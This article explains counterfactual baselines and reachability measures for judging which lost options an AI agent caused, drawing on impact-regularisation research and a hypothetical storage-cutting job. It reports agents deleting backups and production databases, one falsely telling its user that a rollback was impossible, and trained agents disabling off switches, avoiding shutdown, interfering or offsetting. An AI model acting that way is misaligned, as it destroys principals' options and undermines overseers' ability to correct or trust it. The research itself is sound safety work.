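# Counterfactual baselines for judging which lost options an AI agent caused

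## What it means for an agent to cost its principal an option

An AI *agent* is a software system, usually built on a large language model, that carries out a task by acting on other systems, such as by sending mail, editing records, or starting and stopping servers. The *principal* is the person or organisation the agent acts for. An *option* is something the principal could still bring about, such as restoring last week's database, accepting a supplier's offer or keeping a server running for another month. Delegated work closes options all the time, and often that is its purpose. A firm that has an agent book a flight can no longer spend the money on something else. It is harder to work out which losses the agent caused when the principal notices on Friday that it cannot do some of the things it could have done on Monday.

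Judging whether an agent caused its principal to lose an option requires comparing what happened with some other state or course of events, called the *baseline*. An *option loss* is an option that is open in the baseline but closed, or harder to use, in what actually happened. The same missing file can therefore be an option loss relative to one baseline but not another.

AI safety researchers turned to options because preserving them lets a designer limit damage without knowing in advance what the principal will want. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, imagine a factory robot whose designers have specified its goal wrongly. The designers can correct the goal later, but that will be too late if the robot has already broken expensive equipment. An agent that keeps many different goals attainable will probably keep the right one attainable too, without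 being told which one it is. In their small grid worlds, as few as five randomly generated goals were enough to make the agent cautious in this way. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) makes the related point that when a language-model agent has access to tools, one irreversible action early in a long job can restrict every later correction.

A principal can lose an option while keeping everything it uses daily. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) gave small open-weight models access to the databases of an imaginary shop. With the databases in their default settings, 392 trials ended in permanent loss of protected rows. In 215 of those, the only thing lost was a backup copy of the orders table. The shop could trade as before, but it had lost a way of undoing a later mistake.

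### The storage example

In a hypothetical case, a firm asks an agent on Monday to cut its storage bill by Friday, and gives it access to the mailbox for correspondence with suppliers. By Friday the agent has finished, and the firm has lost five options.

| Item | Option the firm had on Monday | How it closed | Other facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Restore a database from a snapshot (a stored copy of its state at one moment) | The agent deleted the snapshot on Monday | The task did not need the deletion |
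| 2 | Buy at the price in a supplier's quote | The quote lapsed on Wednesday | The supplier grants an extension on request; nobody asked for one |
| 3 | Go on using an old server | The agent shut the server down on Tuesday | The server's owner had scheduled the shutdown for Thursday |
| 4 | Use a test environment (a separate set of systems for trying out changes) | The agent cancelled it on Tuesday | The task required the cancellation |
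| 5 | Consult a log archive | A retention rule, which deletes data past a certain age, wiped it on Thursday | The agent had set the rule on Tuesday |

Two of the items have close parallels in the experiments of Kaya and colleagues. Agents told that a disk was nearly full and asked to free space often deleted the backup copy, which was the easiest space to reclaim. In one trial, the agent shortened the retention period of a production audit log from seven days to four, so the loss would come only after the agent had stopped work. Most of the models had between 4 and 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial agents, and the team makes a database tool. The frequencies are therefore weak evidence about agents in general, but the experiments show that both kinds of loss occur.

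### Why a list of what is gone does not settle the matter

The simplest way to draw up such a list is to compare the state of the principal's systems before and after the job. Several recent benchmarks do this. *ComplexMCP* (2026) compares the initial state, the intended final state and the state the agent left behind, and counts the elements that changed but shouldn't have. This method catches damage that coarser checks miss. On the main task in *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), three models produced 20 damaging runs. The test's own goal-checker recorded 18 of them as successes because the damage was in fields the goal didn't cover, and only a comparison of the whole state showed it.

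A state difference shows what the agent caused only if the agent is the sole source of change. Test environments usually meet this condition, but not always. In one trial that Kaya and colleagues describe, every object in the database vanished, although the agent had a read-only task and issued no statement that could have deleted anything. The most likely cause was their own test software, which seems to have restarted a busy server and brought it back up empty. The loss was still attributed to the agent on the basis of the state difference.

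A firm is far messier than a test environment, because colleagues delete things, suppliers change terms and deadlines pass while the agent works. A list of Friday's losses includes all of these, whoever caused them. The list can also miss losses. The lapsed quote in item 2 changed nothing in the firm's own systems, so comparing those systems would not reveal it. An inspection on Wednesday would have found the log archive in item 5 intact, even though the rule that would soon wipe it was already in force.

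An agent's log doesn't establish which lost options the agent caused. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that the common practice of having a judge read a finished transcript and name what went wrong cannot distinguish a cause of the failure from something that merely occurred alongside it. They study why agents fail rather than what other people lose through agents' actions, but the same reasoning applies. A log may show that the agent shut down a server on Tuesday, but not whether the firm would otherwise still have had the server on Friday.

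It is also not enough to ask whether the agent stayed within its permissions. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 office tasks and compared every change they made with a list of the changes the user had authorised. Of the runs that met the user's goal, 12.8% also contained an unauthorised change; on tasks with unambiguous instructions, the share was 4.1%. But the paper states that it measures breaches of authority, not the severity of their consequences. An unauthorised comment on a support ticket may close no options, while an authorised deletion may close several. A test that examines only the changes an agent made also cannot detect a request that the agent never sent.

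### The loss formula

The definition of option loss can take a numerical form:

$$L = \sum_{o} w_o \cdot \max\bigl(0,\; R_{\text{baseline}}(o) - R_{\text{actual}}(o)\bigr)$$

Here *o* runs over the options, *w* is the weight of each option, and *R* is its *reachability*, meaning how surely and how soon the principal can still bring it about from a given state. For each option, the judge subtracts its reachability in what actually happened from its reachability in the baseline, and counts the difference only if it is positive. The total is the weighted sum of these differences.

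The formula adapts a measure called relative reachability, from Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. Their version is

$$d_{RR} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \max\bigl(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\; 0\bigr)$$

where *S* is the set of all possible states of the world, *s<sub>t</sub>* the current state and *s′<sub>t</sub>* the baseline state. In words, it is the average drop in the reachability of every state, as seen from where the agent has brought the world instead of from the baseline. They arrived at it because a simpler measure had failed. That measure asked only whether the agent could get back to the baseline state, and it gave the maximum penalty to any irreversible act, so that breaking one vase scored the same as breaking a hundred. Summing over many states makes the score grow with the damage.

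**Reachability.** Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state *y* from state *x* as

$$R(x;y) = \max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}\,\gamma^{N_\pi(x;y)}$$

The agent picks the best plan π for getting to *y*, *N* is the number of steps in the plan, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts the score for each step. If γ equals 1, delay doesn't affect the score, and reachability is the probability of ever getting to *y*. Suppose a firm could have rolled its website back to last month's version in one hour, but after an agent's work the rollback would take 72 hours and have a 60% chance of working. With γ at 0.99 per hour, reachability falls from 0.99 to 0.6 × 0.99<sup>72</sup>, or about 0.29, a drop of 0.70. With γ at 1, the drop is 0.4. Somebody therefore has to decide how much delay should matter before calculating reachability.

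Real incidents show why reachability is better measured by degree than as a yes or no. Kaya and colleagues describe how, in February 2026, a coding agent at DataTalks.Club deleted a production database together with its automated snapshots. DataTalks.Club got the data back a day later, from a snapshot that Amazon's support staff held internally. Reachability had dropped steeply but not to zero, and recovery depended on another company's help. The result also depends on when reachability is measured. ClickHouse, one of the database systems in their study, by default lets a user restore a table for 480 seconds after dropping it, so a judge would find the option open after five minutes but closed after ten.

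**Whose reachability.** The largest departure from the original is to measure what the principal can still reach, since the question is what the principal lost. Krakovna and colleagues measure what the *agent* can still reach, which makes sense for training because the agent has to compute the number. The two can differ widely. A vase's owner loses something when it breaks, but Turner pointed out that a vase breaking on the other side of the planet will never show up in calculations of what the agent itself can attain. He was commenting on Vika (2020), *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, a post by Victoria Krakovna under her forum name.

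*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) already shifts the measurement from the agent to the human. Building on relative reachability and Turner's work, it measures, roughly, how many goals a person can bring about with reasonable certainty, given what people know and how well they plan. This is a useful correction to the formula above, which counts the best possible plan even if the principal would never think of it. In July 2025 an agent on the Replit platform deleted a production database and then told its user that a rollback was impossible, but the platform's rollback later restored the data. A user who believed the agent would have lost the option of restoring the data for as long as they believed it, even though a planner with perfect knowledge would have had that option throughout.

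Relative reachability covers every possible state and weighs them all equally. Krakovna and colleagues concede that nobody can compute this outside very small worlds, and that people value some states far more than others. They suggest using a set of representative states, with weights learned from human feedback. A judge similarly needs a list of options that matter to the principal, each with a weight. The formula is easiest to abuse in the choice of this list and its weights. If "restore the database", "audit last month's orders" and "compare old and new prices" are separate entries that all depend on the same snapshot, deleting it counts three times. Weights set after the event will favour whatever the principal now happens to miss. Weights that reflect what the principal cared about when it handed over the task are fairer, though harder to establish.

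How the judge words an option also matters. Reachability accounts for time and probability but not price, a gap that Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge. If the option in item 2 is "buy storage at the quoted price", the lapse of the quote eliminates it, but if the option is "buy storage from this supplier", the lapse barely affects it. Similarly, the state "orders table in good order" remains easy to reach without a backup as long as the live data are intact, so the ability to undo a mistake needs its own entry to be counted in the sum.

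The term max(0, …) sets a floor at zero so that gains can't cancel losses. If the agent's savings allow the firm to hire someone, that new option doesn't bring back the snapshot. Turner and colleagues penalised increases as well as decreases because they feared that an agent would avoid shutdown to protect its own abilities. When Krakovna and colleagues tested an agent that could disable its off switch, some of the variants that penalised only decreases led it to do so. This worry is much weaker when the penalty measures the principal's reach rather than the agent's, because switching the agent off is one of the principal's options, and an agent that disables the switch removes that option.

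### Four candidates for the baseline

Everything in the formula except the baseline is a matter of describing what the firm could do and how much it cared. The baseline decides which losses land on the agent. Four candidates deserve a hearing:

- The *starting-state baseline* is the world as it stood when the agent began.
- The *inaction baseline* is the world as it would now be had the agent done nothing from the start, either because it sat idle or because nobody deployed it.
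- The *stepwise inaction baseline* takes the agent's actions one at a time and compares each with the world as it would be had the agent done nothing at that step, with its earlier actions kept.
- The *competent-delegate baseline* is the world as it would be had a competent human received the same task, authority and information.

In the storage example they disagree about several of the five items, most sharply where something else would have closed the option anyway.

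### A penalty in training and a verdict on the past

Researchers devised the starting-state, inaction and stepwise inaction baselines for machines that were still learning. In the scheme of Krakovna and colleagues, an agent in training receives at every step the reward for its task minus a penalty:

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

The term *d* is the deviation from the baseline, and β sets how heavily it counts. The aim is to make the agent careful without designers having to list every kind of damage in advance. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) traces this work from a comparison with inaction in 2017, through relative reachability, to the stepwise version. Designers still choose among the same three. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025), for example, compares them and chooses stepwise inaction.

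The same comparison can also be used after an agent has acted, to judge the effect of what it did. One family of philosophical accounts of harm uses this idea. As *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) summarises them, these accounts hold that a decision harms a person if she would have been better off without it. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for investigating failures in multi-agent systems, applies a version of this idea. It replays the recorded events with one agent suppressed and the others free to react, then takes the fall in the probability of harm as the suppressed agent's effect.

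Some problems that matter to a designer matter little to a judge. Vika objects that computing the inaction baseline requires knowing how many steps have passed since the start, which is awkward for standard training methods, but a judge with a dated record already knows this. Judging is harder in another way. In training, the task reward separates wanted effects from unwanted ones. An agent that makes an omelette is penalized for breaking eggs, but a large enough reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty. A judge has no such reward to set against the loss. The formula can attribute a loss to the agent, but the judge must decide separately whether the task justified it.

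The effect of a badly chosen baseline does carry over from training to verdicts. In Vika's account, the baseline describes what happens by default and is meant to "filter out effects that were not caused by the agent". Suppose a colleague closes an old mailing list while the agent is working, but the baseline still has the list open. In training, the agent is penalised for the colleague's decision and learns to prevent such decisions, a behaviour the literature calls *interference*. In a verdict, the same flaw leads the judge to blame the agent for what the colleague did.

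The inference is less safe in the other direction. Good results in training are some evidence that a baseline attributes losses correctly, but they fall well short of proof. Training needs only to make good behaviour score better than bad, whereas a verdict has to be right about each loss. One of the test worlds of Krakovna and colleagues is a toy restaurant with a moving conveyor belt, where the starting state is out of reach whatever the agent does. The simple measure, which checks only whether the starting state can still be reached, therefore gave the maximum penalty every time. Since no behaviour could lower the penalty, it did not make the agent behave worse, and this combination of baseline and measure passed the test. As a verdict, the penalty would have been absurd, because it would have meant holding every agent fully responsible for the belt's movement.

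The two uses can also overlap, because a reviewer's verdict acts as a penalty if developers train agents on past verdicts or if an agent can work out from its instructions how the reviewer will score the job. An agent that expects blame for the closed mailing list has a reason to stop the colleague from closing it.

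## Comparing with the world as the agent found it

The starting-state baseline is the simplest of the four. A firm using this baseline lists the options it has on Monday morning, then counts every one that is gone or harder to use by Friday. In the loss formula, the baseline state is always the starting state, *s*<sub>0</sub>, however much time has passed.

### The case for it

A judge can only estimate the other three baselines, because they describe events that never took place, but anyone who stored a copy of the starting state can inspect it. Krakovna and colleagues prefer another baseline in *Measuring and avoiding side effects using relative reachability* (2018), the first version of their paper. They acknowledge, however, that the starting state can be much easier to obtain, since the alternative requires simulating what the environment would have done without the agent.

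Verdicts based on the starting state are also hard to skew in one party's favor. Once a file is lost, the agent's supplier would like to believe that somebody was about to delete it anyway, and the firm would like to believe that it would have lasted for years. Nobody can check either belief directly, but the verdict doesn't depend on them. Two reviewers with the same snapshot and the same weighted list of options should reach the same total.

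Vika notes that this baseline also avoids a problem with the inaction baseline, which may reward an agent for undoing its good work. For example, an agent that has rescued a vase may gain by putting it back in danger.

The idea came from research on safe exploration, which studies how a machine can learn by trial and error without getting into positions it cannot leave. Krakovna and colleagues trace it to Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) and to Eysenbach and colleagues (2017). In that approach, the agent learns a reset policy alongside its task and is rewarded under that policy for getting back to a starting state. The expected reward of the reset policy shows how quickly the agent could return, and a sharp fall in it is a sign that the agent is about to do something irreversible. This works as long as nothing except the agent causes irreversible change.

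### The starting state as evidence of what people want

A more ambitious defence is that the starting state deserves protection because people have already arranged it to suit themselves. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) describes a household robot whose owner, Alice, tells it to go to a purple door but forgets to mention the vase in the middle of the room. The robot can still infer that she cares about the vase, because she has been walking around the room for some time and would probably have broken it if she hadn't been avoiding it.

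Their algorithm makes this reasoning precise. For each set of preferences θ that Alice might have, it adds up the probabilities of all the histories that end in the observed state, and then picks the preferences that make this state most likely:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta}\, \ln p(s_0 \mid \theta)$$

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) puts the idea more directly, treating the state of the world as if a human had chosen it from all possible states. On this reading, a firm's systems on Monday morning are a record of what it has chosen to keep. Shah and colleagues note that the longer a vase has stood unbroken, the more reason there is to think somebody cared about it. Similarly, a snapshot that has survived two years of clean-ups is better evidence of what the firm wants to keep than a file that appeared an hour before the agent did.

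But this evidence bears on the weights in the loss formula much more than on the baseline, as one of the paper's tests shows. In that test, the room contains a toy train that runs along a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. A robot penalised for any deviation from the starting state broke the train immediately, because a broken train stays where it is. Another robot used the same starting state to infer Alice's preferences, and it left the train alone. It had learned that broken trains are bad, but it gave no weight to the train's position, which changed all the time and didn't help explain the state of the room.

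Krakovna and colleagues expected the inference method to cause interference too, since it also relies on the starting state. The train result is only weak evidence against that, because the world was tiny, the researchers had chosen its features by hand, and it contained no one-off event, such as a person finishing a meal.

Even as a source of weights, the starting state is incomplete. Shah and colleagues point out that their method would not infer that people want oxygen in the air, because no human arranged for it to be there. In another test, the vase stood far from any route Alice would sensibly have taken, so its survival revealed almost nothing about her wishes, and the robot walked over it. A firm's automatic backups may present the same problem, because nobody has needed them or decided to keep them, yet losing them could be serious.

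The starting state also gives evidence only of what people wanted before they handed over the task. Shah and colleagues found that the preferences they inferred usually favoured leaving things as they were, whereas a task usually asks for some change. In the storage example, the test environment (item 4) existed on Monday because somebody had wanted it, but the instruction to cut the bill is more recent evidence against keeping it.

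### Five losses out of five

Under the starting-state baseline, all five items in the storage example count as losses, because the firm had all five options on Monday and none on Friday. Somebody would have to add the supplier's quote to Monday's list by hand, since it was outside the firm's own systems.

This result is right about the snapshot in item 1 and the log archive in item 5. It is also right about what caused the loss of the test environment, but whether the task justified that loss is a separate question.

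If the agent had sat idle from Monday to Friday, the snapshot, the test environment and the logs would all have survived. The quote would still have lapsed on Wednesday, and the server's owner would still have shut the server down on Thursday. A judge comparing Friday with Monday would blame the idle agent for both losses. It is hard to see how an idle agent could have caused the owner to shut down the server, though one might argue that an agent with access to the mailbox should have asked for an extension of the quote.

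### The sushi experiment

The best-known demonstration of this flaw is a grid world by Krakovna and colleagues, set in a toy restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a person who is about to eat it. The agent has to reach a goal square elsewhere, which earns 50 points and ends the episode, and there is no penalty for moving. The meal is unrelated to the task, and the person would eat it even if the agent were not there.

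The researchers trained the agent for 10,000 episodes using tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table of how good each action has proved in each situation. The agent explored less and less over the first 9,000 episodes, and in the last 1,000 it only used what it had learned. For each type of penalty, they tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that performed best. They averaged the results over 20 repetitions with different random numbers and scaled them so that 1 stood for the desired behaviour and 0 for taking the sushi off the belt.

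With the starting-state baseline, relative reachability scored 0. So did Turner and colleagues' attainable utility measure, which tracks how well the agent could pursue various goals instead of which states it could reach. Under relative reachability, the penalty rises once the person eats the dish, because the agent can no longer bring about the many states that contain it. Taking the dish away keeps those states within reach and the penalty low. This is the same interference as in the closed mailing list example.

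An agent with no penalty scored 0.8, so the starting-state penalties made performance worse here. With either inaction baseline, every measure scored close to 1. The simple measure of whether the baseline state can still be reached did not produce interference even with the starting state, because its penalty was stuck at the maximum. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a summary of this work, says the measure avoided interference "arguably, for the wrong reason".

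The score of 0 shows that the penalty gives the agent an incentive to interfere, but not how strong that incentive is. The agent earned its 50 points whether or not it took the dish, and the detour didn't reduce its reward, so even a small penalty was probably enough to make it take the dish. In a setting where interfering reduces the agent's reward, a weak penalty might not be enough.

Turner and colleagues found the same behaviour with different code and a different world, in which a pallet slides towards a person. They compared seven agents, including one without any penalty. Only the agent with the starting-state baseline went out of its way to block the pallet. They also note that this baseline can penalise ordinary changes such as the movement of a clock's hands.

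Researchers have largely stopped using the starting state as a baseline for training. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* reports that recent work mainly uses the two inaction baselines. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) set the starting state aside after a paragraph because "this level of stagnation" seems undesirable in the real world.

### What the flaw does to a verdict

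A judge using the starting-state baseline would charge even a well-behaved agent with the loss of the eaten dish. The size of the error is easy to write down. Let *R*<sub>0</sub> be the reachability of an option at the start, *R*<sub>without</sub> its reachability now had the agent not acted, and *R*<sub>actual</sub> its reachability as things turned out. Then

$$R_0 - R_{\text{actual}} = (R_0 - R_{\text{without}}) + (R_{\text{without}} - R_{\text{actual}})$$

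The first bracket is the change in the option caused by the rest of the world, and the second is the change caused by the agent. If an option was at 0.9 on Monday, would have fallen to 0.5 without the agent, and in fact fell to 0.2, the starting-state baseline gives a loss of 0.7, though the agent caused only 0.3 of it.

The error therefore grows with how long the job lasts and how busy the firm is, neither of which reflects how carefully the agent worked. It also makes agents hard to compare, because a careless agent on a quiet system could be judged better than a careful one that spent a month in a busy office.

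### The snapshot as a first list

A defender of the snapshot can accept all this and still use Monday's state to list candidate losses, then use another baseline to remove those the agent did not cause. This is practical because it limits arguments about what might have happened to a few options. If Monday's snapshot lists 200 options and 195 are just as easy to use on Friday, the judge can normally concentrate on the other five.

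However, attribution then depends entirely on the second baseline, and the arguments that the snapshot was supposed to rule out come back for each disputed entry. A less obvious problem is that a filter can only remove entries from Monday's list, which leaves out every option that arose later. Suppose a second supplier emails a better offer on Tuesday, valid until the following week, and the agent declines it without asking anyone. The firm could not have accepted that offer on Monday and cannot accept it on Friday, so a comparison of the two days shows no loss. In the notation above, *R*<sub>0</sub> and *R*<sub>actual</sub> are both 0, but *R*<sub>without</sub> might be 0.8, in which case the agent caused a large loss that filtering Monday's list would miss.

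The first list must therefore include options that opened while the agent was working, and finding those requires a record of events as well as a snapshot. With that addition the proposal is sound, but it now uses the starting state as evidence rather than as the baseline.

### Moving the starting point forward

Another possible fix is to measure each action against the world just before it. Less time then passes between the two states, so fewer outside changes affect the comparison. In the discussion under Vika's post, Turner wrote that he liked this idea a lot but that it seemed to create "pretty heavy shutdown avoidance incentives". If a running agent lets somebody switch it off, it loses the ability to pursue almost any goal, which is an enormous drop from the present. The penalty for that drop would give it a reason to stay on.

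His remark concerns a comparison point that moves with the agent. Experiments that used the fixed starting state gave conflicting results. Krakovna and colleagues found that agents left the off switch alone under every penalty with this baseline, and they suggest this is probably because disabling the switch is irreversible. Turner and colleagues found that the agent with this baseline disabled the switch unless the penalty's weight exceeded 1, and the default weight was 0.67. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* identifies this as the only difference between the two sets of results.

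Measuring the principal's options instead of the agent's weakens the agent's incentive to resist being switched off, but doesn't remove it. If the firm switches the agent off on Wednesday, the firm loses the options it had only through the agent. A comparison with Monday would count those losses as caused by the agent, even though the firm made the decision. An agent trained on such verdicts would therefore still have some reason to resist.

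### Where the baseline is enough

If only the agent can change the systems in question, they would have stayed in their starting state had it not acted. The first bracket in the equation above is then zero, and the starting-state and inaction baselines give the same answer. This happens in one of the test worlds of Krakovna and colleagues, where the agent has to push a box out of its way and nothing else moves. Much the same is true of an agent that edits a private copy of a code repository or tidies a database that nobody else can write to.

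Retention rules, expiry dates and scheduled jobs all change a system without anyone touching it, so a judge should check for them as well as for other people's actions. Even a closed test can have a source of change other than the agent. In the experiments of Kaya and colleagues, the test software apparently emptied a database.

Comparing the options before and after a task is more accurate when the task is short, because there is less time for anything else to close them. If other people and processes close one listed option per eight-hour working day on average, a five-day job will produce about five losses wrongly attributed to the agent. A ten-minute job will produce about 0.02, or one in every 48 jobs. For such short jobs the comparison is easy and nearly always right, and a judge needs a better baseline only when somebody disputes a specific loss.

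## Comparing with a world in which the agent did nothing

A judge can settle a disputed loss by comparing Friday as it turned out with the Friday the firm would have had if the agent had done nothing since Monday. Colleagues, suppliers and expiry dates carry on in both worlds. An option that they close without the agent's help is closed in both, so it doesn't count. This is the inaction baseline, which Naiff and Goel write as

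$$s^{b}_t = T_{\varnothing}^{\,t}(s_0)$$

Here *s*<sub>0</sub> is the starting state, and *T*<sub>∅</sub> advances the world by one step in which the agent does nothing. Applying *T*<sub>∅</sub> to *s*<sub>0</sub> *t* times gives the baseline after *t* steps.

### What the comparison catches

In training, this baseline removes the reason to interfere, which is why the agent in the sushi restaurant left the dish alone. Turner and colleagues tested the baseline in five small worlds in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019). The agent kept the crate out of the corner, avoided bumping into a person, left its off switch alone and let the pallet pass. It failed only the test for offsetting, the habit of undoing one's own effects to get back to the baseline.

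The inaction baseline's greatest strength for a verdict is that it includes delayed effects. In the storage example, the retention rule took two days to wipe the log archive. The archive would still exist on Friday if the agent had done nothing, so the judge can attribute the loss to the agent without having noticed the rule on Tuesday or predicted its effect.

Losses caused by several actions together are just as easy to attribute. Suppose a database has two backup copies and the agent deletes one on Monday and the other on Tuesday. The firm can no longer restore the database, but it could have if the agent had done nothing, so the judge doesn't need to decide which deletion was responsible. The baseline also covers options that arose during the job, such as the second supplier's offer that the agent declined on Tuesday.

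The drawback is that a judge has to estimate this baseline. Krakovna and colleagues gave their program a perfect model of each toy world, so it could calculate exactly what inaction would have led to, but no firm has such a model of itself.

### Sitting idle and never being deployed

"The agent did nothing" can mean that the agent was running but took no action, or that nobody ever switched it on. Krakovna and colleagues use the first meaning. They assume the agent has an action equivalent to being off for one step, and their baseline agent always takes it. Vika likens doing nothing to never being deployed, but *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* points out that the two can differ because an agent's mere presence may change its environment.

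The never-deployed version comes from Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*. They imagine that the signal to switch on an AI travels along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. Let *X* be the event that the signal gets through and ¬*X* the event that the gas blocks it. The AI has low impact if the world given *X* is not too different from the world given ¬*X*.

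The wire is useful because it fails at random. A firm that leaves its agent off for a week may have a reason, such as a hiring freeze or an unusually small storage bill, and that reason may also affect the firm's options. Comparing weeks with and without the agent would then mix the agent's effects with those of the hiring freeze. Armstrong and Levinstein use ordinary conditional probability for simplicity, but they note that counterfactual suppositions may suit someone who wants to know only what *X* causes. A judge wants to know exactly that, and should imagine the same firm on the same Monday with only the agent missing.

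People would still react to the agent's absence. *Humans get different counterfactuals*, a post that Armstrong and Levinstein refer to, describes two ways this could spoil the comparison. People might conclude from such an unlikely failure that their whole picture of the world was wrong, or they might switch the AI on again. The post suggests adding an earlier point of failure that blocks the signal 1% of the time, and making the two failures look the same to people. If the gas blocks the signal once in a million times, anyone who sees a failure will be about 99.99% sure that it happened at the earlier point. A 1% risk is also large enough for people to plan for. Firms sometimes have such plans, and a written procedure for days when the agent is down is good evidence of what the firm would have done without it.

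### The storage example under both versions

If the agent had done nothing, the firm would still have lost the quote and the server, so this baseline attributes only the other three losses to the agent.

If nobody had deployed the agent, a manager would have had to handle the storage bill and the supplier's mail. Several answers therefore depend on what that manager would have done.

| Item | Agent sat idle | Nobody deployed the agent |
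|---|---|---|
| 1. Snapshot | Loss | Loss, unless the manager would have deleted it to save money |
| 2. Quote | No loss | Loss if the manager would have asked for an extension |
| 3. Server | No loss | No loss |
| 4. Test environment | Loss | No loss if the manager would have cut the bill by hand |
| 5. Log archive | Loss | Loss, unless the manager would have set a similar rule |

If the judge thinks there is a 60% chance that the manager would have asked for an extension, the quote's reachability in the baseline is 0.6 and the loss is 0.6 before weighting. A judge who puts the chance at 10% gets a loss of 0.1. No one can tell from the agent's log which judge is right, because they disagree about what the manager would have done.

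The idle version looks safer in this comparison, but the comparison leaves out the harm from relying on the agent. The quote may have lapsed because everyone believed the agent was looking after the mailbox, and an idle agent would have created the same false belief.

Armstrong and Levinstein wanted to prevent this kind of effect by sealing the AI in a box, so that nobody outside could tell whether it was running. Any difference between the two worlds would then come from the AI's decisions and not from people's knowledge that it existed. A firm can't seal off an agent it has asked to handle its mail.

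The idle version works worst when the agent takes over something already in motion. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* gives the example of an agent that takes control of a moving car from a human. If the agent then does nothing, the car will probably crash, and almost any driving looks harmless compared with a crash. Or suppose an agent takes over monitoring a database at night, and the database will become corrupt unless somebody frees disk space. If the agent frees the space but wipes half the tables, comparing with the idle version shows no loss. In the never-deployed version, the person who used to monitor the database would still have been there, so the wiped tables count as a loss.

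Neither version works well when a substitute would have done the agent's task. *Low impact*, an encyclopedia-style article, describes two AI systems with the same task, each ready to take over if the other fails. Each can reason that its own inaction would change almost nothing, although together they may change a great deal. Similarly, if a firm would have replaced its agent with another copy of the same software, that copy might well have deleted the same snapshot, and the comparison would then count neither copy as the cause of the loss.

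### Events that could have gone either way

The formula for the baseline gives a single state only in a world without chance. Naiff and Goel note that in any other world the baseline is a random variable, so the judge has to decide how to account for luck.

Suppose a disk holding some old contracts had a 10% chance of failing during the week, and it did fail, for reasons unrelated to the agent. If the judge computes the baseline by averaging over all the ways the week might have gone, the contracts' reachability there is 0.9. Their actual reachability is 0, so the agent appears to have caused a loss of 0.9. To avoid this error, the judge should keep the disk failure in the baseline, because the disk would have failed even if the agent had done nothing.

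Holding luck fixed goes wrong when the agent's own actions disturb events in ways that nobody could foresee. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter on the day of a very close election. The voter has apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice partly because of this, and Alice wins. If everything else is held fixed, the AI changed the result of the election. They think this shouldn't count as a high impact, because many small things could have swung such a close vote. They propose measuring the AI's effect by how much it changed Alice's chances of winning, as predicted before breakfast, and that change is close to zero. A judge can hold fixed the chance events that the agent could not have influenced and compare probabilities for those it disturbed unpredictably.

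### The vase on the conveyor belt

Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated offsetting in a grid world where a conveyor belt carries a vase, which breaks if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off the belt and loses none for moving. The episode lasts 20 steps. The desired behaviour is to take the vase off and then leave it alone. An agent with no penalty scored 0.98 on a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 is offsetting.

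With the inaction baseline, several penalties led the agent to take the vase off the belt, collect the points and put the vase back. The vase breaks in the world where the agent does nothing, so a rescued vase counts as a deviation, and the agent is penalized for it at every later step. Letting the vase break stops the penalty, and the agent keeps its 50 points.

Of the eight penalties that the researchers combined with this baseline, five produced offsetting and two did not. The eighth avoided it some of the time, probably because training had not converged. The results depended on how each penalty treated delay and gains:

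- With γ below 1, it takes time to get from an intact vase to a broken one, so the rescue makes some states harder to reach and incurs a penalty.
- With γ equal to 1, delay doesn't matter. The agent can always put the vase back, so no state becomes unreachable, the rescue costs nothing and there is nothing to offset. Both of the penalties that reliably avoided offsetting worked this way.
- One penalty with γ equal to 1 counted gains in reachability as well as falls. An intact vase makes more states reachable than a broken one, so the agent paid for the rescue and then reversed it.

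Offsetting did not occur with the starting-state or stepwise inaction baselines. The vase is intact in the starting state, so breaking it takes the agent further from that baseline.

*Low impact* describes a more alarming case, in which an AI has cured cancer and must keep its other effects small. Fewer people die each year than would have without the AI. The AI could restore the baseline by using other means to keep the annual number of deaths constant.

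### Saving an option and then destroying it

The loss formula for verdicts gives an agent less reason to offset. It counts only options that the principal values, and few people value having a broken vase. It also ignores gains. The formula therefore assigns no loss to rescuing the vase, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back.

The verdict is still wrong. The vase would have broken without the agent, so *R*<sub>baseline</sub> is 0 for the option of using it, and max(0, 0 − *R*<sub>actual</sub>) is 0 whether or not the vase survives. An agent that rescues the vase and then smashes it therefore gets the same score as one that rescues it and leaves it safely on a shelf.

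Suppose, in a variation on the storage example, that the agent gets the supplier's quote extended by two weeks and then turns it down on Thursday without asking anyone. This baseline shows no loss, because the quote would have lapsed on Wednesday if the agent had done nothing. That is right in one sense, since the firm is no worse off than it would have been with an idle agent, but the agent still gave up a good offer that the firm had on Wednesday evening. If the extended quote had already been in the mailbox when the agent started, the same refusal would have counted as a loss.

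The time between the two actions also matters. Naiff and Goel argue that undoing a recent change may do little harm, whereas undoing an old one can do a lot because people have made decisions that depend on it. Comparing with inaction captures some of this harm. Suppose the firm rejects a rival offer because of the extension, and the agent then turns down the extended quote. The firm has lost the rival offer too, and the judge can count that loss because the offer would still have been open if the agent had done nothing. The total doesn't include reliance that closes no listed option, such as a week spent planning around the extended quote.

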